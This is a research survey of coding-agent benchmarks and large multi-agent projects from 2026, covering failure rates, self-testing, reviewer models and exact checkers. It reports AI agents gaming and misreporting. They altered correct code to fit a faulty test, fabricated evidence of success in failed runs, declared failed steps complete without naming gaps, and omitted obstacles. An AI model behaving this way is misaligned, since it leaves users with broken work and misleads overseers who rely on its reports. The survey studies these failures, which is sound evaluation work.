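BOBA-Bench covers only Python, and its median project has just 424 lines of code in 18 files at the start of its first chain. An agent can read all of that, so agents face almost none of the search problems that arise in systems with millions of lines. In a large codebase, a series of requests would combine those problems with the difficulty of building on earlier mistakes, and agents would probably do worse.

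The requests in a chain also depend on each other less than the name suggests. About 73% of requests after the first use something that an earlier request introduced, but only 29% use something from the request immediately before. In a typical chain, the longest run of dependent requests is about six.

The specifications are also a weakness. Models wrote and approved them while able to see the hidden tests, and no human review has been completed. The judge attributed 795 failures to the tests, which suggests that some requests left out details needed to pass them. If the same share of first failures had this cause, removing them would lower the average first-failure rate from about 4.5% to 3.8% per request and raise strict completion from 40% to about 46%. The real effect is probably smaller, since the first judge suspected the tests in 24% of first failures and 38% of later ones.

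Memorization of the projects could raise scores. Given the first part of a change from one of the projects, Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 reproduced the rest almost word for word in 14–19% of cases. They didn't clearly complete more chains in the projects they remembered, but the samples are too small to rule out a benefit of about ten points.

### Growing complexity and duplication

Tests can't measure how well code is organised. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents write programs from scratch and then extend them. The benchmark now has 36 problems with 196 stages. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for text, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, search by code structure, automatic corrections and finally three more languages. An agent that ties the first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it at the second stage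 and again at the fifth.

The specifications describe only what the program does from the outside, so the agent makes every decision about its internal design. BOBA-Bench leaves the agent fewer design decisions because its projects already have a human design and its specifications name the functions that the tests call.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Structural erosion occurs when more and more of the program's logic ends up in a few complicated functions. They start from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with every "if" and every loop. Each function gets a mass,

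mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

and then

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose the bookshop has one long pricing function of 100 lines with complexity 16, and eight short functions of 25 lines each with complexity 4. The long function has a mass of 160 and the short ones have 20 each, so erosion is 160/320 = 50%. An agent then adds gift cards and shipping costs inside the pricing function, which grows to 144 lines and complexity 25. Its mass rises to 300, and erosion rises to 65%. Erosion would have fallen if the agent had put the same logic in new short functions.

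The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

The test covered fifteen models, the strongest of them from spring 2026. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Compared with 473 human-written open-source Python projects, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose, and both measures rose several times faster. However, the human projects addressed different problems, and a program built from scratch in a few large steps may deteriorate faster than an established one, whether a human or an agent writes it.

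No agent passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all tests at 14.8% of checkpoints, or 28.1% excluding tests carried over from earlier checkpoints. Between the start and the end of a problem, the share of checkpoints with all core tests passing fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. Later checkpoints may simply be harder. Orlanski and colleagues couldn't tell whether that explained these changes, because no agent started a late checkpoint from well-organised code that someone else had written.

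BOBA-Bench includes that comparison and found a gap of about one point. This is compatible with the finding that code steadily worsens, because an agent can still extend code correctly for another dozen requests after it has become longer and more tangled. BOBA-Bench measured only whether the next request passed, not how hard the code would be for a person to read or how it would hold up after 100 requests. It also tested newer models on projects whose basic design came from people.

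*SlopCodeBench* itself also provides little evidence that erosion causes failures. GPT-5.5 had the least eroded code and the best score, but Kimi K2.6 tied for third with some of the most eroded code. Prompts that asked for clean code cut initial verbosity by up to a third, but they didn't slow its growth, and the pass rate fell by 2.3 points. If messy code were the main reason for failure at this length, cleaner code should have raised the pass rate. For agents working over ten or twenty requests, undetected mistakes are the better-documented danger, while erosion may mostly be a problem for people who later maintain the code.

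### Whole products

In ViBench 2.0, which Catasta published in November 2026, agents build each web product over about 14 requests, and the product is graded only at the end. The strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans, but at most 65% of their builds worked fully.

A failure rate of 3% per request, close to the rate at which Opus 5.5 first failed on BOBA-Bench, would compound to leave 65% of projects without a failure after 14 requests. The comparison with ViBench is loose, because ViBench doesn't count faults that an agent repairs before the end. But it suggests that even the best agents leave about one lasting fault in every 30 requests, both on products with a user interface and on small Python libraries.

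No open-weight model delivered a working product, although the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash was competitive on BOBA-Bench. The benchmarks may have tested different open models. Building whole products could also be harder for these models, since each feature has to work in the browser as well as in the code behind it.

Scores can look much better when models build a product in one go. On Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench*, where models build web applications from scratch, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 93.77% on 11 November 2026. That score includes credit for partly working applications, so it is more comparable to ViBench's 98% than to its 65%.

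On the eight products that Replit has made public, pass@1 rose from 3% to 53% over three model releases, while the cost per build fell by more than half. If those products also take about 14 requests each, the failure rate per request fell from roughly 22% to 4%. At a failure rate of 1%, about 87% of products would fully work after 14 requests, but only 37% would after 100.

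## How agents check their work and what outside checks recover

Agents rarely miss mistakes because they failed to test. On BOBA-Bench they tested nearly every submission, but a pass on their own tests was almost no evidence that the code was correct. Those tests had passed before 59% of the faulty submissions and about 61% of the correct ones. The second figure is calculated from the failure rates in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*.

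### Tests that share the code's mistake

Suppose the bookshop pays all refunds in euros, and the owner asks the agent to convert foreign orders "at the rate of the day", meaning the day of the sale. The agent takes it to mean the day of the refund and writes this function and test:

```
double refundInEuros(Order order) {
    return order.price / rate(order.currency, today());
}

// the agent's test
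assert(refundInEuros(order) == order.price / rate("USD", today()));
```

The test would catch a slip, such as multiplying by the rate instead of dividing, but not the misreading, because the agent used the same misreading to work out the expected answer. More tests like it would also pass. An old refund that a bookkeeper had calculated by hand would expose the mistake, because the expected amount would not come from the agent.

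A wrong test can also lead an agent to break correct code. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a run in which Qwen 3.8 Max, while building a mail server, wrote a test with one mail command's arguments in the wrong order. It then reversed the arguments in its code to make the test pass, even though the official standard was in its working folder.

Tests that models write from the specification, without looking at any code, are still unreliable. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests this way and then ran them on the developers' correct code. The correct code passed 56% of the test suites by Claude Fable 5 and 30–42% of those by the other three models. Between 11% and 24% of the suites didn't run, which may partly explain the low pass rates. When such a test fails, the agent has to work out whether the test or the code is wrong.

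Agents sometimes submit code even though their own test output shows a failure. Cuadron and Gupta examined 300 faulty submissions by five models. In at least 43 of them, the agent's test output named a test that later failed in grading, and that test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it.

### When errors start and when they show

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced how errors developed in 1,184 failed runs and compared them with 610 successful ones. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, worked in three scaffolds on 89 tasks from the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. For each failed run, two people checked a model's draft notes against the full record and marked three moments: the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

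Half of the failed runs had made the decisive error by step 7, were beyond recovery by about step 12 and showed the first sign of trouble by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In one failed run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a project's repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository left it in the wrong folder but printed no error, so it built the whole site there. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when git reported that the folder wasn't a repository.

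In 58% of the failed runs, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error but ignored, forgot or misread it, or never checked. The most common cause, at 31%, was an untested assumption about the task or the machine. Lack of knowledge or skill accounted for another 33%.

Agents recovered from at least one mistake in 71% of successful runs. Error signals appeared in about three-quarters of both successful and failed runs. Before the point of no return, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones.

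That gap probably exaggerates the difference in attentiveness. In failed runs, the first signal often came after the point of no return, so the agent had little to respond to before then. The people who marked that point also knew how each run ended. In addition, a run in which the agent responded well enough to recover would usually have counted as a success.

Few agents stopped soon after passing the point of no return. In 24% of failed runs, the agent mostly kept repairing the wrong problem, which used up 39% of all steps taken after that point. In 26%, it fabricated evidence of success, usually starting at or after the point of no return. Newer models may fabricate evidence less often, but the timing is a reason to check claims of success most carefully after a long struggle.

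### Reading, validating and run length

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) looked for habits that distinguish successful agents, using 9,374 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The runs came from 19 agents built from 14 models and eight scaffolds. Agents that read more code before their first edit resolved more tasks (correlation 0.68), and so did agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation, such as running tests (0.50). Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing resolved fewer (−0.78).

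With only 19 agents, these correlations can't show that a given agent would do better if it read or tested more. Stronger models may read more, test more and also write better code. One agent resolved 78% of the tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation. The six agents examined most closely barely changed these habits between small and large fixes, so the habits seem to depend more on the agent than on the task.

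The same data help explain why failed runs tend to be longer. All 19 agents took more steps when they failed than when they succeeded, by 14% to 112%, which agrees with the earlier finding by Majgaonkar and colleagues. But agents take longer on hard tasks whether or not they solve them, so Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the agents that succeeded took more steps, averaging 44.0 compared with 39.6 for those that failed.

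This comparison has the opposite weakness, because the agents that solve a given task are mostly the stronger ones, which may run longer for other reasons. Zeng and colleagues compared sessions with the same model and task and found that passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long, with a median ratio of 1.05. Run length alone is therefore a poor predictor of failure.

An agent's own tests can also miss a wrong fix when the agent has misjudged the cause of a bug. Every agent failed 12 tasks whose reference patches changed at most ten lines in one file. The most successful agents found the right file in all 12 and wrote fixes that passed their own tests, but in ten of the tasks they repaired the wrong part of the program.

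One of these bugs was in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution for display. When a user saved the figure, Matplotlib stored the doubled value, so each save and reload doubled the resolution again. The developers changed three lines so that Matplotlib stored the original value. The agent instead edited four display files to prevent the doubling in the first place.

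Some of these 12 tasks may be unfair, because faulty tests like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified are especially likely in tasks that every agent fails.

### Stopping early and reporting success

Zeng and colleagues published Multi-step SWE in November 2026. Each of its 69 tasks is a series of 5 to 15 large requests on one codebase. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then upgrades it from version 5.1 to 5.5, one release at a time. The agent has two to four hours for each step and starts from the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests grade every step, and most of them also recheck earlier work. The agent solves a task only if it passes every step.

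Nine models attempted each task four times. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best solve rate, 18.5%, and passed 56.8% of individual steps. Thirty-eight tasks were not solved by any model. Some of these failures involve correct code, because 18 tasks require the agent to speed up a library, and correct code fails if it isn't faster than the reference solution.

Agents passed 70% of the steps that followed a passed step but only 14% of those that followed a failed one. Broken code from the earlier step explains some of this gap, but so does difficulty, since agents fail more often at every step of a hard task. No agent attempted the steps after a failure starting from correct code, which would have separated the two causes.

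Agents seldom failed because they ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the time limit, and for six of the nine models, the typical failed step used between a quarter and just over a third of the time available. Zeng and colleagues estimate from a sample of 2,157 final reports that in 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no shortcomings. In another 26%, it listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. It gave no final report in 19% and cited the time limit in 3%.

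An agent's report that a step is complete is more reliable from some models than from others. Across all models, 65% of steps failed, as did 57% of the steps that the agent reported complete without naming any gaps. For Claude Opus 5.5, the failure rate was 43% overall and 26% for steps with such a report. For Grok 4.7, the rates were 86% and 82%. Opus 5.5 also named gaps in 68% of its failed steps, a higher share than any other model. This helps a person who reads the report, but Opus 5.5 could have used the remaining time to close the gaps.

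Newer models don't always report problems more openly. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two of its alignment tests the two new models failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

Zeng and colleagues compared passing and failing runs of the same step and found that they differed mainly in what the agent checked its work against. Failing agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 built software that arranges the elements of a web page. The software passed every public test but gave some floating elements (ones that text flows around) the wrong size. Two public tests covered floating elements, compared with 22 hidden tests.

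Agents passed more often when they compared their program with an independent reference. For a task on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Claude Opus 5.5 found and built an established conformance test suite and fixed the bugs it exposed. Gemini 4 Argon tested only against one existing TLS program and failed. In a migration task, two agents upgraded a library without being asked, which changed how the application responded to two web requests. One compared the result with the original application, saw the difference and reversed the upgrade. The other, GPT-6 Astra, kept the upgrade and failed.

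In other runs, the agent noticed a sign of a bug and found a reason to dismiss it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation required zero. It accepted the result because code from the previous release did the same. It then stopped with more than three hours left. Zeng and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

### Other models as reviewers

Another model might find mistakes that an agent misses in its own work. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by having ten models review finished work from BOBA-Bench, written by the same ten models. They took 109 faulty solutions from each model and paired each one with a correct solution by that model to the same request. The reviewer saw one solution at a time, without knowing which model had written it, and could write and run its own tests before accepting or rejecting it.

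| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42% | 57% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 9% |

Seven reviewers were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Overall, reviewers were right 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

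The last column shows how often a reviewer accepted the correct solution and rejected the faulty one. GPT-6 Astra did this for only 9% of pairs, compared with about 25% (0.60 × 0.42) if its verdicts on the two solutions had been unrelated. It usually gave both solutions the same verdict, so its decision seems to have depended more on the request than on the code.

Even the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, would add little protection. If it reviewed a set of submissions of which 8.6% were faulty, the average on BOBA-Bench, only about 22% of those it rejected would be faulty. Among those it accepted, about 7.3% would still be faulty.

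The three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong solutions, compared with 37–52% of other models' wrong solutions. This fits the idea that a model is likely to repeat its own misreading when it reviews its code. But the GPT models also accepted their own correct solutions more often than other models', so they may be biased toward code written their way.

The test was hard for reviewers because every faulty solution had already satisfied the agent that wrote it. In some cases the hidden test was probably also stricter than the specification, so a reviewer who read only the specification couldn't have detected the fault.

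A model can also monitor a run in progress, but it tends to detect trouble too late. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of 600 runs, cut off at various points, and asked whether the agent had already passed the point of no return. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it flagged only 18% of the runs that had passed that point when given just the task's name, and 29% when given a summary of the task's requirements. At best, it raised the alarm before the point of no return in 9% of failures.

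### What one outside message recovers

A person who tries a new feature can often tell that it doesn't work without knowing why. Cuadron and Gupta measured how much this limited feedback helps. They ran the 280 chains again. Whenever the hidden tests failed after one of the first 19 requests, they opened a new conversation, repeated the specification and told the agent that external verification had failed, but not which tests had failed. The agent had one chance to repair the code before the next request.

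Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, and all ten models improved, by 1 to 22 percentage points. For seven of them, the gain was too large to attribute to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 67% to 74% and Claude Opus 5 from 61% to 70%. Between 26% and 55% of chains still ended with failing tests, depending on the model.

The repairs also caused new failures. The share of chains in which a working test broke at some point rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, although the increase was statistically clear for only four models. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the new conversation, in which the agent has to work out again how the code fits together before it can repair it. The repair rounds added 47 to 294 model calls per chain.

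Further experiments varied the message. These runs used a single conversation for the whole chain, so the results aren't directly comparable with the 51% and 59%. The table shows the share of mistakes that two models repaired.

| Message to the agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Verification failed", once | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| The same message with the names of the failing tests, once | 46.4% | 46.8% |
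| "Verification failed", up to three times | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| "Verification failed", up to eight times | 53.9% | 58.7% |

A single message that named the failing tests worked about as well as repeating the bare message three times. A test's name can direct the agent to the faulty behaviour even though the agent can't see the test.

Each repetition of the message led to fewer new repairs. If every attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, eight attempts would repair 94% of mistakes (1 − 0.7⁸), but GPT-5.6 Sol repaired only 54%. Some mistakes are therefore much harder for the agent to find than others. An agent that has misread the request may keep repairing code that isn't the problem. If a hidden test is stricter than the specification, the agent may have no way to know what to change.

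Models seem to fail less often on later requests after repairing a mistake. Given a single message, five models repaired 29–45% of their mistakes. They then failed 3–12% of the requests that followed a repaired mistake and 23–31% of those that followed an unrepaired one. The repaired mistakes were probably in easier parts of the projects, which would explain some of the difference. Starting a new conversation without the message did not reduce failures on the next request for any of the three models tested, so the new conversation alone doesn't explain the benefit.

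Real users sometimes report faults mistakenly. To measure the effect, Cuadron and Gupta had two models work through 100 chains and randomly returned the same failure message for some of their correct submissions.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 44% | 49% |
| Message after every real failure, no false alarms | 60% | 64% |
| False alarms on 10% of correct submissions | 58% | 64% |
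| False alarms on 50% of correct submissions | 47% | 53% |

After a single false alarm, the agent usually changed something but broke working code only about 1.5% of the time. But when half of all correct submissions drew a false alarm, each chain averaged seven or eight, which should be enough to end about a tenth of the chains. False alarms did end 10% of GPT-5.6 Sol's chains and 12% of GPT-6 Astra's. They also took up about a third of all model calls. Users should therefore speak up when they are fairly sure something is wrong, but routinely telling the agent that it has failed would waste most of the benefit.

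The messages in these experiments came from hidden tests that already existed. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that running the tests costs about a tenth of a cent per check, but this excludes the cost of writing them. A user without such tests has to try each feature by hand and may overlook an older feature that the latest change broke.

### Test feedback and human guidance

People can also help before anything goes wrong. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares human guidance with test feedback on 20 long tasks, chosen from about 1,000 university assignments and real workflows because Codex couldn't complete them reliably. The projects average 104 files and more than 15,000 lines of code, and a typical task would take an expert over 16 hours.

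In one condition, the agent received a plan without code before it started. In another, it could ask a person for help up to three times, and the person explained the next steps but gave no code. In a third, which Feng and colleagues call "self-correction", the agent had three rounds and received the results of the grading tests after each one, so it didn't have to find its own mistakes.

| Condition | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code |
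|---|---|---|
| One round, no help | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Three rounds with test results | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Human plan | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Human help on request | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Human plan and help | 50.0% | 61.7% |

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, self-correction using test feedback more than doubled one model's success rate and more than tripled the other's. The full combination of a plan and human help did better by 10.0 and 6.7 percentage points, but those differences are only six and four runs out of 60 and could be due to chance. These results don't support the paper's description of the gains from self-correction as marginal and those from human guidance as significantly higher.

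A plan did save time. Claude Opus 4.6 took 15 minutes per task with a plan, 18 minutes without help and 44 minutes with three rounds of test feedback. These times don't include writing the plan, which requires knowing roughly how to solve the task.

As on BOBA-Bench, repairs sometimes broke other code. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all the tests of existing behaviour in 78% of runs after a single round without help and in 95% after the second round. After the third, the figure fell to 90%, even though more of the requested features worked. GPT-5.3-Codex improved in both the second and third rounds and reached 100%. With only 20 tasks, these differences are small, but they are a reason to rerun the older tests after every repair.

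## Large projects that agents have completed

In 2026, agents also finished projects much larger than many of the tasks they failed at. They rebuilt whole programs, wrote a C compiler that can build Linux, and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code that a computer can check. In each case the agents could check their work against something exact, such as the original program or a proof checker. That may be why they succeeded, but these projects also had large budgets and unusually precise goals.

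### Rebuilding programs without the source code

In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR and released in June 2026, agents rebuild 25 command-line programs, including compression tools, interpreters and bioinformatics software. The agent can run the original program with any input and read its documentation, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. It has to work out the structure of the new program itself.

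Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and the agent's version must produce exactly the same output as the original on all of them. The agent sees about two-thirds of the tests and can have its code scored on them during the run. Epoch AI holds back the rest, so a program that only looks up the visible answers fails. Grading takes place on a separate system without the original program, so a solution that secretly calls the original also fails.

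Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Unsuccessful runs typically passed at least 90% of the tests. The results look better when only the best of many runs is counted. By that measure, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%, according to the benchmark's paper, as quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026).

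In Epoch AI's main example, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for evolutionary trees with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The work took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The remaining test covers a rarely used command that edits dates, so strictly speaking the task remains unsolved.

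Opus 4.7 also rebuilt pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language, according to the paper. The Decoder, however, reported that no model solved any of the largest tasks. Both can be true if the copies of the largest programs narrowly missed a perfect score, as the copies of gotree did. Line counts are also only a rough guide to difficulty. The paper lists 87,000 lines for qsv_select, which only selects and reorders the columns of a table.

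Agents had the most trouble with ruff, which checks and formats Python code. They also struggled with a mathematics package and a library that authenticates email. Four of the 25 programs never had a run above 99%. Long runs were also expensive, and one attempt at a large task lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

The original programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs the models showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they did seem to have memorised. Memorisation may still have helped, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the results.

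### A similar benchmark with no visible tests

A month earlier, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) had given agents much the same task in *ProgramBench*, and none could do it. The benchmark, mainly from Meta, has 200 programs, from small utilities to the video tool FFmpeg. The median program has 8,635 lines of code and 770 tests. Again, the agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but has no source code or internet access. But here it sees none of the tests.

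Nine models ran in mini-SWE-agent, with a limit of 1,000 steps and six hours. No model passed all the tests for any program, even the smallest. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

The limits seldom stopped the agents, which submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs. Opus 4.7 averaged 93 calls per program, at a cost of $3.81. GPT-5.4 made only 16 calls and wrote nearly all its code in a single step. Among the versions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had 1,173 lines in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. These versions are probably shorter partly because they lack some features, since they could fail up to a quarter of the tests.

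Some of the tests may be unfair. The agent that wrote them could read the source code, so they can cover behaviour that an outsider would have no reason to try. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives the example of seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, whose tests use two commands that aren't mentioned in the documentation given to the agent being tested. This contradicts an audit by Yang and colleagues, who found no tests of undocumented commands in any of the 200 tasks.

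One unfair test is enough to prevent a perfect score. But unfair tests would explain why Opus 4.7 so rarely reached 95% only if they made up more than one in 20 tests for nearly every program.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is an attempt by a separate company to make this kind of benchmark fairer. Vetto didn't repair Meta's 200 tasks. It built 50 new ones with more checks at each stage:

- Five models write tests in up to 15 independent attempts, which broadens the range of behaviour the tests cover.
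- Vetto then removes duplicate tests, so an agent can't earn most of its score by getting one simple behaviour right many times.
- Other agents look for leaked source code in the workspace, judge the quality of the tests and try to cheat.
- Human reviewers settle unclear cases and decide which tasks to accept.

This version uses new programs, so a higher score on it wouldn't by itself show that unfair tests had lowered agents' scores on the original.

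### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, from February 2026, describes a project by a team of agents, whereas a single agent did all the work in both benchmarks. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler without internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor, as well as large programs such as PostgreSQL, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

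The team had no leader. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git, which tracks changes to the code, forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted the text file. A new session then started with no memory of the last one, so Carlini had the agents keep notes on the state of the project. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

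Running 16 agents in parallel worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents began to compile Linux, which amounted to one enormous test. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in those files. If it failed, the script moved some of them back to GCC and tried again. If one file in 1,000 were faulty, halving the candidates each time would find it in about ten builds. This let each agent look for a different bug in a different set of files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

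Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and tools around the agents. He watched for mistakes and wrote tests to catch them. Late in the project, the agents often broke old features when they added new ones, so he introduced automatic checks to block such changes. New features and fixes still frequently broke old features near the end.

The compiler relies on GCC to build part of Linux for x86 processors. Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode on these processors, and the code for that stage must fit in 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's output took more than 60. Its own assembler and linker were still unreliable, and it can't build every project. The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.

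### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,500 parts

Agents have also completed a much larger project in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, but someone first has to write out all the steps in full. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote out the proof in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

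People wrote the one-line statement of the goal. According to Anthropic's technical report, they wrote no other mathematics, though they occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them.

The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that members of DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, helped to build. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a single tree of statements linked by proofs. One agent can prove theorem A by assuming B and C while others prove B and C. Lean checks that A follows from B and C exactly as written, so an agent that uses B never has to read its proof. This rules out most of the integration failures that occur in ordinary software. A badly chosen intermediate statement can waste work, but it can't make the final theorem false, because Lean checks the whole chain of proofs down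 to the goal.

Two months later, Anthropic repeated the project with a bigger team. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which 1,000 agents used general tools and a shared database. The run took 30 hours. *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that one agent led the other 999 and that no human directed them.

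| | C compiler | Fermat, September | Fermat, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 16 | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Internal model, similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days | 30 hours |
| How agents shared the work | Claim files and git | Tree of theorems | Lead agent and shared database |
| Human role | Wrote tests and tools, added more as problems appeared | Stated the goal, occasionally commented on priorities | No direction during the run |
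| Checker | Test suites and GCC | Lean | Lean |

The second run was about nine times as fast, but it probably used more agent-hours. If all 1,000 agents worked throughout, they put in 30,000 hours. The September team would have needed more than 110 agents working around the clock to match that. The model and the tools had also changed, so the two runs don't show how much of the speedup came from the size of the team.

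Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) may help explain why theorem proving suits large teams. Agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools that take a well-defined request and return a well-defined result. They have trouble working as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. A theorem statement is about as well defined as a request can be. The compiler team had no hierarchy, and its worst problem arose when the work could no longer be divided into separate pieces.

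### Does an exact checker explain the successes?

A checker changes the arithmetic of a long job. Without one, even a 99.9% success rate per part would give less than one chance in a trillion of getting 29,500 independent parts all right. If a checker rejects every faulty part and the agent tries again, mistakes cost extra attempts instead of ruining the result. For n parts, each with success probability p:

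expected attempts = n / p

Even at p = 0.5, the whole job would take about 59,000 attempts. The formula optimistically assumes that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. On BOBA-Bench, repeated messages that a request had failed led to fewer and fewer new repairs.

The parts also have to be small enough for an agent to get right. The Fermat proof averages about 440 lines per theorem, and each compiler session added about 50 lines to the final code, although the agents also wrote code that they later replaced. These parts are no larger than the single features that agents often complete.

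The compiler project is the most direct evidence for this explanation. Building Linux was already an exact test, but a failure showed only that there was a fault somewhere. The agents made progress again once GCC made it possible to narrow the fault down to particular files. Since the agents and the goal hadn't changed, the better feedback is the most likely reason, although Carlini didn't run a controlled comparison.

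ProgramBench is the clearest evidence that an exact reference is not enough. Agents had the original program, as exact a reference as the one in MirrorCode, yet Opus 4.7 solved none of the tasks, compared with 56% on MirrorCode. One likely reason is that MirrorCode has visible tests, so a failing test showed the agent that it still had work to do. On ProgramBench, the agent had to think of every input worth comparing, and it usually stopped long before its time ran out. But Epoch AI also made far larger budgets available for MirrorCode and chose different programs. Researchers would have to run MirrorCode without its visible tests to separate these causes.

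Other results also show that a checker isn't enough. When Carlini tried the compiler project with earlier models, Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. In the migrations that Hong and colleagues studied, agents had the original program and its source code, but only 28 of 520 attempts passed every check.

Some successes don't depend on an exact checker. In Catasta's ViBench 2.0, the best model often built fully working web products with no original to copy. A precise specification also helps in its own right, as it did on LoLBench when agents received the file layout and interfaces.

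Even an exact checker covers only what it was built to check. Carlini's test suites checked whether compiled programs gave the right results, but the compiler's weak points include how fast those programs run and the quality of its own code. MirrorCode compares only output, so a solution can pass and still be slow or hard to maintain.

The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made it accept a few lines of nonsense as a proof of the theorem. The bug has no bearing on whether Anthropic's 13 million lines are correct. But agents that search for anything a checker will accept could find such a bug by accident.

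All these jobs also had known solutions. The programs in MirrorCode already existed, C compilers have existed for decades, and mathematicians had accepted Wiles's proof long before the agents started. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to write the Fermat proof in Lean, made the same point in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, where he said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. A company that asks for a new product can't usually supply a finished version for comparison.

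Companies are more likely to publish a project that worked, so the team projects look more typical than they are. One success also doesn't show how often such projects succeed. Selection bias affects Carlini's account less than most because he also reports how earlier models failed. MirrorCode and ProgramBench count every failure, so they are better evidence of what to expect from a new project.

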